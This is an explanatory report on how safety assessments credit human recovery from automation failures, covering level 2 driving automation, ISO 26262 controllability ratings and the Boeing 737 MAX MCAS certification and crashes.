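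*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Each study compared manual driving with level 2 automation, which the driver must supervise. Nineteen studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on. The effect was about half a standard deviation, conventionally considered medium, and did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, where a driver might be checking the automation. But drivers also looked more at things outside the car that had nothing to do with driving, so extra checking can't explain the whole increase.

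The evidence that drivers take up other activities, such as texting, is weaker. The small overall increase came from three simulator samples with a large effect, while the seven on-road samples showed no significant change. This may be because an experimenter sat in the car in nearly all of the on-road studies. If drivers behave better when someone is watching, these studies underestimate how often they do other things when alone. People may also take more risks in a simulator because they can't get hurt.

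Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in mental workload between supervising the automation and driving manually, although the result depended on how researchers measured workload. Drivers rated manual driving as harder only when they had to do a second task in both conditions. Reaction-time tests pointed slightly towards more workload with the automation on. Small studies with large effects were over-represented, which suggests that some null results went unpublished.

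These results fit poorly with the idea that drivers look away simply because automation leaves them spare capacity. Vasta and Biondi suggest that bored drivers look for stimulation to bring their workload back to a comfortable level. If so, experience may make the problem worse, because one study they discuss found that only drivers used to level 2 systems felt less workload with the automation on. These drivers may be the most inclined to find something else to do. Most experiments last an hour or two, which is too short to show how the same driver behaves after a year with the car.

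The meta-analysis also doesn't show how many crashes the extra glances cause, because it combined different measures of where drivers looked, and the danger of a glance depends on how long it lasts. Under US guidelines for in-car devices, a task counts as distracting if it takes the driver's eyes off the road for more than two seconds at a time or more than 12 seconds in total, though some researchers consider these limits too strict.

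### Taking over in time

To judge whether a driver can recover, an analyst has to compare the takeover time with the time budget. The takeover time is how long the driver needs to regain effective control after a warning or the first sign of trouble. The time budget is how long the driver has before recovery becomes impossible. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) starts to follow a false lane marking, and the driver must correct it within four seconds. If the driver has just begun a two-second glance at a phone, the car covers 60 metres before they look up. They then have two seconds to see the drift, realise that the car will not correct it, and steer.

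At level 2, the software may not detect its own mistake, so the driver may have to notice the problem and take over without a warning. At level 3, the car's request to take over may interrupt something else the driver is doing. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, analyse this as a switch between tasks, which may also involve a switch between senses. A driver listening to a podcast must switch from listening to looking. A driver reading a message is already using their eyes but must turn them to the road, and may also be holding a phone.

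Putting hands on the wheel is only part of a takeover. The operators Bainbridge described could act quickly only on minimal information, and a driver who grabs the wheel at once may likewise steer before checking the next lane. A short average takeover time can therefore mislead if it measures only the driver's first movement. An average also hides the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Those drivers matter for the controllability ratings in car safety standards, which depend on how many people can avoid harm.

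Bainbridge proposed matching the response to the speed of the failure. If operators can safely take several minutes to work out what is wrong, they can shut the process down themselves. If the failure develops somewhat faster, they may manage with responses they have practised many times in a realistic simulator. If it takes only a few seconds and gives no warning, the response must be automatic. If an automatic response is impossible and the potential harm is unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. By this standard, a car that can leave its lane within four seconds needs an automatic defence, because few drivers have ever practised the correction.

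### What driver monitoring can do

Many cars with partial automation now check whether the driver is paying attention. Some use a sensor that detects hands on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to track the driver's eyes or head. If the driver seems inattentive for too long, the car gives a warning.

A camera system directly addresses the behaviour that Vasta and Biondi found, because it can detect when a driver looks away and prompt them to look back. A wheel sensor is less effective because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message. Either system needs a set time to wait before it warns the driver. A short wait produces many unnecessary warnings, which drivers may learn to ignore, but a long wait uses up the time budget. In the four-second example, a warning after three seconds would leave the driver one second to recover.

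Warnings help less when a driver is looking at the road but has stopped thinking about it. The operators who copied down readings without noticing them were doing what the plant required, and a driver can likewise satisfy a camera by facing the road. A driver may also see a problem without understanding it. The nine Boeing 747 pilots looked at the wrong cruise mode and did nothing, and a driver may similarly see the car drift and wait for it to correct itself, because it always has before. A warning about inattention would not help this driver, who needs to know that the software has lost track of the lane.

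Driver monitoring doesn't maintain skill either. To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested that they take manual control for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where that was impractical. At one automated plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual during night shifts when no managers were present. Most drivers still steer on many trips, so skill loss is probably a smaller problem for them now than inattention. Skill loss could become a bigger problem as cars do more of the driving. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely have to intervene.

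Monitoring the driver is more useful if the car can also act on the result. A car that detects an unresponsive driver could slow down and stop instead of only repeating its warning. This protects a driver who has fallen asleep, but not one who glances away just as a steering error occurs, because the danger has passed or the car has crashed before the system can detect that the driver isn't responding.

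## How risk calculations take credit for human recovery

Before designers decide how much effort to spend on preventing a fault, they have to estimate how many drivers would recover from it. If nearly everyone would recover, a simpler and cheaper design may be good enough. ISO 26262, the international standard for hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software in cars, calls this estimate controllability and includes it in its risk ratings. If the estimate is too optimistic, engineers may build the automation to a lower standard than its drivers need.

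### From three ratings to an integrity level

Analysts combine a hazard, such as the car leaving its lane, with a driving situation, such as a motorway at high speed. They rate each combination for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is the harm a crash would cause, and exposure is how likely the car is to be in that situation. Controllability is how well the people involved, including pedestrians and other drivers, can avoid the harm by reacting in time. The table follows the class definitions in Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, and adds the shares of drivers from an annex to the standard.

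| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable: at least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable: at least 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control: fewer than 90% avoid harm |
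| 4 | – | High probability | – |

A lookup table in the standard turns the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Adding the class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, the most demanding level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total, or a 0 in any class, means QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers use the level to decide how rigorously to design and test the parts that prevent the hazard.

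Moving one controllability class therefore changes the ASIL by one level. C1 allows up to 1% of drivers to fail to control the event and C2 allows up to 10%, so a tenfold change in the estimated failure rate can move the ASIL by a single level. C3 has no minimum share of drivers who must be able to control the event, so one that 80% could control gets the same class as one that nobody could. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, analysts have to make many assumptions to choose a class, even with the annex's examples.

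### Unintended steering in a lane-centring car

Becker and colleagues rated a generic lane-centring system for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Suppose a car travelling at 100 to 130 kilometres per hour on a divided highway leaves its lane and hits a solid obstacle. The crash could kill someone, so the severity is S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time on divided highways at these speeds, so the exposure is E4.

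Controllability depends on the fault. If the system steers too little, an attentive driver can supply the rest. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) gives this case C1, so the total is 8 and the level is B. If the driver is not engaged in driving, the class becomes C3 and the level rises to D. Unintended steering, in which the system turns too far or the wrong way, gets C3 even with an attentive driver. The analysis takes no credit for the driver here, presumably because the car would leave the lane too quickly for the driver to correct it.

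Becker and colleagues repeated this for 48 driving situations and gave each hazard its highest level. These are their results for level 2 automation, which the driver must supervise:

| Hazard | Driver engaged | Driver not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering | B | D |
| Too much steering | D | D |
| Unexpected loss of lane centring | B | D |
| Faulty transfer of control between driver and system | B | D |
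| Lane centring impedes another vehicle system | B | D |

"Not engaged" means that the driver may not be watching the road or may be unable to resume control at once for some other reason. This differs from having hands off the wheel. *Controllability of Partially Automated Driving functions* (2015) compared a system that let drivers take their hands off for ten seconds with one that allowed 120 seconds, and found that most drivers kept their hands on the wheel even with the 120-second system. But a driver who is holding the wheel may still be reading a message.

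Taking the hands off the wheel could still change the rating. A report from VDA, the German car industry association, lists reduced attention and the extra time drivers need to get their hands back to the wheel as separate concerns about hands-off driving. If an analyst judged that a watchful driver with free hands belonged in C2, too little steering would be rated ASIL C. If the driver had also stopped watching, it would be rated ASIL D.

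Becker and colleagues reserve the "engaged" column, and the B rating that comes with it, for systems whose design ensures that drivers stay engaged. Telling drivers in the manual to pay attention is not enough, because the team had seen reports of drivers misusing level 2 systems despite such warnings. A faulty system may be able to give a warning and switch off if the driver is attentive, but otherwise it may have to keep steering after the first fault, which usually requires duplicate sensors or controllers.

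The same problem affects parts that engineers may have approved years earlier. In Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, the ratings for ordinary power steering and brakes assume an engaged driver. Once automation operates those parts, that assumption may no longer hold, and the steering may need redundancy that a manually driven car does not need.

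### The driver behind the ratings

Monkhouse traces controllability in cars to DRIVE, a European research programme of the early 1990s. Its researchers sorted hazardous events into five categories, from "nuisance only", with no chance of an accident, to "uncontrollable", where nothing a person did could help. The MISRA guidelines for vehicle software, and later ISO 26262, combined controllability with the likely severity of the accident. The CAST project tested the idea in a vehicle simulator and confirmed that accidents became more likely as controllability fell. For the hazards it simulated, the results also correlated with ratings that engineers had made beforehand at their desks.

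Monkhouse identifies three assumptions behind these ratings. The first is that the driver is always in full control of the car and responsible for it, which she traces to the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on traffic rules. The second is that the driver is always aware of the traffic and of any change in how the car responds. The third is that a function that fails can simply shut down, because the driver can carry on without it.

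These assumptions work well for many conventional faults. If an engine delivers too much power, the driver feels the car surge and recovers by easing off the accelerator, a pedal they are already using. Engineers can define how much surge a driver can handle. For instance, acceleration must not exceed what the driver requested by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. They then program the controller to limit the engine before the surge exceeds that limit.

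Adaptive cruise control weakens the assumptions, because the driver must notice when the car ahead brakes harder than the system can match. Lane-keeping assistance weakens them further, because it corrects the steering when a distracted driver drifts out of the lane. Shutting it down after a fault may therefore remove the help when the driver is least able to manage without it.

### Military software and process plants

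The US military standard MIL-STD-882 classifies software by how much control it has. In the older version 882C, Category I covered software with full control over a system and no possibility of human intervention. Category IIb covered software that displayed information on which an operator had to act immediately, and Category IV covered software with no safety-critical control. The later 882E has five categories: autonomous, semi-autonomous, redundant fault tolerant, influential and no safety impact. According to LDRA, a software tools company, engineers combine the category with the severity of a possible accident to decide how much safety work the software needs.

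These categories also depend on whether something else can intervene. A presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, defines redundant fault tolerant software as software that needs another controller to complete its command. The definition assumes that the safeguards can respond "within any time-critical period". An engineer counting a driver as one of those safeguards would therefore need evidence about takeover times, as for a C1 rating.

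MIL-STD-882 practice is stricter about unproven software. Another NDIA presentation quotes guidance that analysts should set the probability of a software error to 1 in a fault tree unless analysis supports a lower figure. A comparable rule for cars would rate every hazardous event C3 for controllability until the carmaker produced evidence for a better class.

Engineers in process plants often assign the person a human error probability, which is the chance of getting a particular task wrong on one occasion. In layers of protection analysis, one of the methods in IEC 61508, the general safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, analysts list the safeguards between a fault and an accident and multiply the probabilities that each will fail. They commonly use 0.1 as the probability that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm, provided that the alarm is clear and the operator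 has enough time and knows what to do. The operators at Moerdijk did not know what their alarms meant, so 0.1 would have been far too low.

The best-known source of human error probabilities is Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for nuclear plants. Its standard probability that a control-room crew fails to diagnose an abnormal event is 1 after one minute, 0.1 after ten and 0.01 after 20. The crew therefore gets almost no credit at first. These figures don't transfer to cars, because correcting the steering is much simpler than diagnosing a reactor fault, but they do make the available time part of the calculation.

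### The arithmetic of a human backup

Suppose a lane-centring system makes 1,000 dangerous steering errors in a million hours of driving, and drivers miss 2% of them, causing 20 crashes. If engineers cut the errors to 100, the predicted number of crashes falls to two, assuming drivers still miss only 2% of the errors.

The correct formula is:

P(crash) = P(automation error) × P(driver misses it, given that error)

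The second probability applies to drivers who are used to the system, in the conditions where the error occurs. Analysts can replace it with a general figure for driver error only if the two failures are independent. The next table uses invented figures to show what could happen if drivers check less as errors become rarer.

| Automation errors per million hours | Share drivers miss | Actual crashes | Crashes predicted with a constant 2% |
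|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 0.2 |

The automation in the last row is 100 times more reliable than in the first, but there are a quarter as many crashes, so the prediction is too low by a factor of 25. Better automation still helps in this example. It would cause more crashes only if the share of errors that drivers miss rose by a larger factor than the number of errors fell.

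It is uncertain how steeply the share rises in real cars. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people missed more failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, but the level of reliability made no significant difference. The pattern in the table is plausible, but its numbers are not suitable for rating a car.

The system's errors and the driver's misses can also be related because one condition affects both. In a hypothetical case, low sun on worn markings accounts for 5% of driving hours. In those hours the system makes 1,000 errors per million hours and drivers miss 20% of them, because the sun is in their eyes too. In the other 95%, the system makes ten errors per million hours and drivers miss 1%. Over a million hours there are about 60 errors, and the chance of a miss averages about 2% across those hours, so multiplying the averages predicts 1.2 crashes.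 Calculating the two conditions separately gives about ten. The dependence could also make crashes rarer than the averages predict, since some people concentrate harder on a difficult road.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook corrects for dependence between human tasks, such as one operator checking another's work. If the checker would miss a share N of errors when working independently, the share rises to (1 + 19N)/20 under low dependence and (1 + N)/2 under high dependence. A checker who would miss 2% of errors independently would miss about 7% under low dependence and 51% under high dependence. The formulas are only a rough guide to a person checking software, but they show how much even modest dependence can reduce the credit for checking.

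ISO 26262 avoids this mistake in principle, because controllability refers to what happens once the hazardous event has begun. An expert can still make the mistake by imagining an alert driver who has never used the feature when choosing the controllability class. The resulting rating can also make that class too optimistic. A D rating leads engineers to build more reliable automation, which may make drivers less attentive than the expert assumed at the start of development.

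### When the system works as designed

A car can follow a worn lane marking into a barrier without any part breaking. Monkhouse notes that some engineers count such performance limits as "malfunctioning behaviour" under ISO 26262, while many restrict the term to component faults and design errors.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that come from an inadequate specification or from the limited performance of parts such as sensors and algorithms. Analysts look for conditions that could trigger a hazard, such as low sun on a worn marking, and classify the risk with the scheme from ISO 26262. They also set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum hourly rate for a particular dangerous behaviour, and test whether the car meets it.

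The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under ISO's 2019 forerunner to the standard, analysts consider misuse both in combination with dangerous system behaviour and as a possible direct trigger of a hazardous event. For example, a driver might be reading a message when the steering drifts, or might turn on lane centring on a road it was not designed for. Because the carmaker can foresee both kinds of misuse, it has to do more than point out that the driver broke the rules.

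The standard excludes deliberate "feature abuse", but the boundary is unclear. The 2019 text described abuse as intentional alteration of the system's operation, which would fit a driver who attaches a weight to the wheel to fool a sensor. The draft scope of the second edition instead excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". Applying this exclusion to reading a phone in a level 2 car, as a carmaker might argue for, would be a poor interpretation, because drivers look away often enough for any carmaker to foresee it.

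The second edition of ISO 21448 has been a working draft since July 2026, according to ISO. Its scope includes remote users and communication with a back office where these can affect the car's decisions and create a hazard. ISO 26262 is also due for a third edition. Part 6, which covers software, is at the stage where ISO consults its members. ISO began a new version of Part 3, which contains the risk ratings, in October 2024. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 remain in force.

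### Should experts still choose the rating?

Experts usually choose the controllability class from their knowledge of the feature and of how cars handle. Monkhouse defends this practice for conventional cars, because manufacturers have developed them gradually and the driver's controls have changed little in a century. The CAST results support her. Engineers also have shared guidance, such as SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), which gives example results for systems that control a car's motion. Experts can rate a feature before anyone has built it, when changing the design is still cheap.

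Testing every rating would be expensive. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can control an event, a carmaker would have to test 29 randomly chosen drivers, and all of them would have to recover. To show that at least 99% can, it would have to test 299, again with no failures. Each driver could take part only once, because the event would not surprise them a second time, and the carmaker would have to repeat the test for other events.

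Much of the experts' experience comes from cars whose drivers were already steering, so it doesn't tell them how many people will be watching the road after a year with lane centring. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability at levels 4 and 5, so they used C3 throughout. Even severity, which is simpler to rate, can be rated inconsistently. In NHTSA's appendices, a low-speed head-on collision on the same type of road gets S2 under one hazard and S1 under another, and that difference alone changes the result from ASIL A to QM. It did not affect the final levels, because other situations had higher ratings.

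The two sides are partly talking about different estimates. Experts are well placed to judge whether an alert driver could correct a given steering error in time, but estimating how many drivers will be alert requires data from people who have used the system for months. Until a carmaker has such data, C3 is the safer class for any event that a driver must notice without a warning, though it may make some systems more expensive than they need to be. A carmaker that wants a lower rating could show that its driver monitoring brings people's attention back in time.

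## Assumptions about pilots in aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers, like carmakers, rate a failure partly by what they expect a person to do about it. If they expect pilots to be able to correct the failure, they can put it in a less serious class, and the safety rules allow it to happen more often. Boeing relied on this expectation for one function of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

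### How a crew response lowers the class

An aircraft safety assessment begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers work out what would happen if each aircraft function failed or malfunctioned, and they put each failure into one of five classes according to its effect. The class determines how often the failure is allowed to occur. The table is based on *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

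| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously or fatally injured | About 1 in 10 million |
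| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit goes back to Concorde. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. A single fault, such as a broken sensor, must also never be able to cause a catastrophic failure, however reliable the part is.

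When engineers judge how severe a failure's effect would be, they consider how the pilots would respond. Suppose a false sensor reading makes the automation push the nose down. If nobody corrects it, the aircraft crashes, so the failure is classified as catastrophic. If engineers expect the pilots to correct it promptly, the only remaining effect may be extra work for the crew, and the failure is then classified as major. A major failure is permitted to be 10,000 times more probable than a catastrophic one, and it may result from a single cause.

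Suppose the sensor gives a false reading once in a million flight hours. This easily meets the limit for a major failure. But if one crew in 100 fails to recover, there will be a crash every 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit for a catastrophe. To stay within that limit, at least 999 crews in 1,000 would have to recover. Engineers don't do this calculation, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew errors. Instead, if they judge the crew's response reliable, they treat it as certain.

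### What a manufacturer should now show

The 2024 circular's section on flightcrew action lists three things to consider: the information the crew receives, the complexity of the action and the pilots' response time. A manufacturer may take credit for the action if it needs no exceptional skill or strength and doesn't jeopardise the crew's other safety tasks. The credit should be consistent with experience in service and with acceptable human factors evaluations, which examine how people perform with the equipment. The flight manual should describe the action.

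If an aircraft meets the safety rule only because of something the crew does, the manufacturer should verify that the system gives the indication in every relevant situation, that the crew will recognise it, and that there is a "reasonable expectation" they will act correctly and in time. Engineers should consult pilots and human factors specialists, and complex cases may need a simulator or flight test. Engineers should also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. According to the FAA, crew action should not take the place of proper system design.

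These checks cover much of what a pilot needs to carry out a safety duty, but they are weak because the circular does not specify what share of crews must succeed. If the indications seem recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may assume that the crew will do what is necessary. ISO 26262 does set a minimum share of drivers who must succeed for its better controllability classes.

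### MCAS and its sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing responded with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how it worked on the aircraft Boeing first delivered:

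1. MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. It acted when a sensor showed too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. At too high an angle the wing stalls, meaning that it loses lift.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they used the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

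The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, compares this with an earlier version of MCAS on a US Air Force tanker. The tanker's MCAS used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the control column.

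MCAS also became more powerful during development. At first it worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against their trim inputs, and another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on either accident flight. Participants in a review meeting that month decided that the problem did not require a redesign.

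### The response Boeing assumed and tested

Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. It expected pilots to notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the control column getting heavier, and to be able to hold the aircraft level with the column or the trim switches. If the stabiliser kept moving by itself, Boeing expected them to recognise a familiar failure called a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure, which includes disconnecting the electric trim motor with two cutout switches and trimming by hand.

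Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and these were consistent with FAA guidance. According to the House committee, Boeing assumed that pilots would take four seconds to recognise a failure and react. The committee also cites an international review panel that found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on these response times.

Boeing tested pilots' response in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and having pilots assess the result. Its engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, because they wanted to evaluate the response to the movement whatever its cause. In the real aircraft, however, the faulty reading also set off warnings. The stick shaker vibrated the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and the alerts IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE meant that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings did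 not match the first officer's.

| What the pilots faced | Boeing's simulator test | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabiliser movement and a heavier control column | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes | Yes |
| IAS DISAGREE | No | Yes | Yes |
| ALT DISAGREE | No | Yes | Yes |
| Master Caution, a general alert | No | Not reported | Yes |

The test could therefore show whether a pilot could counter a moving stabiliser, but not whether a crew would identify that problem among several warnings that suggested other faults. After the 2016 redesign, pilots assessed MCAS again in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the same hazard classification.

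Boeing also had a worse result from 2012, when two of its pilots faced a runaway stabiliser in a simulator during a steadily tightening turn. One reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten seconds and judged the failure catastrophic. An engineer then asked whether Boeing should rely on pilots' training and knowledge of MCAS, or class the failure as catastrophic on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise it quickly enough.

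Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, describing the failure as hazardous with a typical reaction time of about four seconds and catastrophic with one of more than ten. The turn was outside the normal range of flight, so the result does not directly contradict the "major" classification. But it shows that a slow reaction could make the failure catastrophic, and that even a test pilot could react slowly. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA, although Boeing was not required to.

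On 30 March 2016, a few hours after its managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, and most MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed. This left them vulnerable to an automation surprise that they could not have prevented by watching the displays more closely.

### Three flights with a faulty reading

The first crew to face the problem, on the Lion Air flight before the accident, survived. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS moved the stabiliser several times, and the crew countered each movement before they realised that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the stabiliser motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain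 told an engineer that the speed and altitude readings had disagreed.

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air 610 on 29 October 2018, with a different crew and the same fault. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They countered it, and MCAS acted again about five seconds later. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, and retracted them again. Over the next six minutes MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people aboard died.

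On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a faulty angle-of-attack reading. The agency told pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The first MCAS movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about 12 seconds after it started. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and used them. But the stabiliser was still set too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column. Shortly before the crash, someone apparently turned the electric trim back on, and the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

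The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. Boeing had also underestimated the effect of repeated activations. Its engineers and pilots had discussed them during development and decided they were no worse than a single one, but did not put this reasoning in the formal certification records. After the Lion Air crash, investigators found in a simulator that two activations without a pilot response made the column too heavy to move.

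The AOA Disagree alert, which warns that readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors don't match, might also have helped. It was supposed to be standard on the MAX. According to the House committee, it did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing knew this but kept delivering aircraft.

### The NTSB's recommendations

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. They fall into three themes:

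- **Existing aircraft.** Boeing should reassess every 737 MAX safety assessment that relies on an immediate and correct response to unexpected control movements. The reassessment should include all the alerts that might occur together, and Boeing should improve the design, procedures or training where necessary. Manufacturers of other airliners should do the same, and the FAA should inform foreign regulators.
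- **Testing assumptions.** The FAA should develop methods for checking how pilots recognise and respond to failures, then write them into its rules and guidance.
- **Diagnosis in the cockpit.** The FAA should set design standards for tools that show pilots which failure to deal with first, then require airliners to have them.

The recommendation on diagnosis addresses a problem older than the MAX. The NTSB compares the crews' situation with that of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors. French investigators found that the successive failure messages had not helped that crew identify the cause or find the right procedure. The lack of a method for testing assumptions also predated the MAX. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design and called for better ways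 to validate expected responses.

### Which repairs are binding

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. The law directs the FAA to require applicants for airliner certificates to disclose safety-critical information, according to the agency's draft notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*. Because of another part of the law, the FAA's 2024 circular emphasises that manufacturers should document failure modes and pilots' response times. These provisions address Boeing's failure to disclose the ten-second result, but an assumption can still be wrong after it is disclosed.

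The FAA's new system safety rule took effect on 26 September 2024 and is intended to make safety assessment requirements "more comprehensive and consistent" (FAA, 2024). The rule is binding and requires designers to give crews the information they need to correct an unsafe condition in time. Only part of it can be a response to the MAX, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had adopted a working group's changes to the equivalent rule in 2003, according to the text reproduced by NIST (2024), the US standards agency.

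The detailed guidance on checking the crew's response is in the circular, which does not have the force of law, so a manufacturer may propose another way to comply. An engineer who followed the circular would consider the number of simultaneous failures and the crew's training, and would have trouble defending a test like Boeing's. But the circular doesn't provide the standard method that the NTSB wanted.

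EASA has proposed something closer to such a method in *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*. This memorandum covers how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure, and includes criteria for how closely to examine an assumption about pilots. It was still a proposal when FlightGlobal reported on it. Under a separate EASA memorandum on aircraft already in service, manufacturers should look for events in which crews depart from the behaviour assumed at certification, and assess the danger. The Lion Air flight before the accident was such an event, but the next crash came too soon for a slow review to help.

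Industry has produced voluntary methods. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association had its human factors group review the recommendations from the MAX investigations. The group's report, GAMA (2023), makes 15 recommendations on 12 topics, including assumptions about crews, pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots. The association followed it with GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), which sets out four steps:

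1. Identify an error the crew could make.
2. Rate its severity without any safeguards.
3. Identify safeguards.
4. Rate the severity again with them in place.

For MCAS, an analyst might start by supposing that the crew treats the stick shaker and the airspeed warning as the main problem and never uses the cutout switches. Without safeguards, that error could be catastrophic. The analyst could then judge how much a second sensor or a clearer alert would each reduce the danger. The method starts with a possible crew error, whereas Boeing started by assuming the crew would respond correctly. But the method relies on analysts to think of the error, and GAMA offers it only as a resource.

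GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) discusses who should represent an ordinary crew in a test. The 2023 review had called for industry to define the roles of flight test pilots, production test pilots and regulators' pilots. Test pilots may know the system well and expect something to go wrong, so a regulator can learn more from airline pilots who don't know which failure is coming.

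The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) looks ahead to more heavily automated aircraft. The agency dated it September 2025 and, according to Broderick, in *FAA Releases Aircraft Automation 'Framework' Principles*, released it some time after finalising it internally. The framework sorts automation by task into four categories:

| Category | Who performs the task | Must the pilot monitor it? |
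|---|---|---|
| Assistive | The pilot, with help from the automation | Yes |
| Supervised | The automation, but the pilot can take over | Yes |
| Alternative | The automation in some conditions, the pilot in others | Not while the automation is operating |
| Autonomous | The automation, and the pilot has no means to do it | No |

Boeing's assessment treated MCAS like supervised automation, since it relied on pilots to notice and correct unwanted movements. But Boeing removed MCAS from the manual, so pilots had to supervise a function they didn't know existed. Under the framework, the manufacturer is responsible for designing a system that is safe with the pilot performance it expects, and for making sure that a qualified pilot can carry out the assigned role. The FAA also acknowledges that traditional methods of assessing failures don't consider the range of pilots' behaviour. However, it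 calls the framework "an initial step", and the framework doesn't yet impose any new requirements on manufacturers.

### Would better-trained crews have coped?

After the crashes, some people claimed that US-trained pilots would have saved the aircraft. The best evidence for this view is the flight before Lion Air 610. Its crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft, used an existing procedure and landed safely. The Lion Air 610 crew had about six minutes of repeated activations in which to do the same, far longer than four seconds. Training on this particular failure might well have saved them.

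The Ethiopian flight is harder to explain this way. Its crew used the cutout switches, as the FAA's directive instructed, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. More training might have led them to trim fully before they switched off the trim motor, or to leave it off afterwards. But they would have had to do this with the stick shaker active and their instruments disagreeing.

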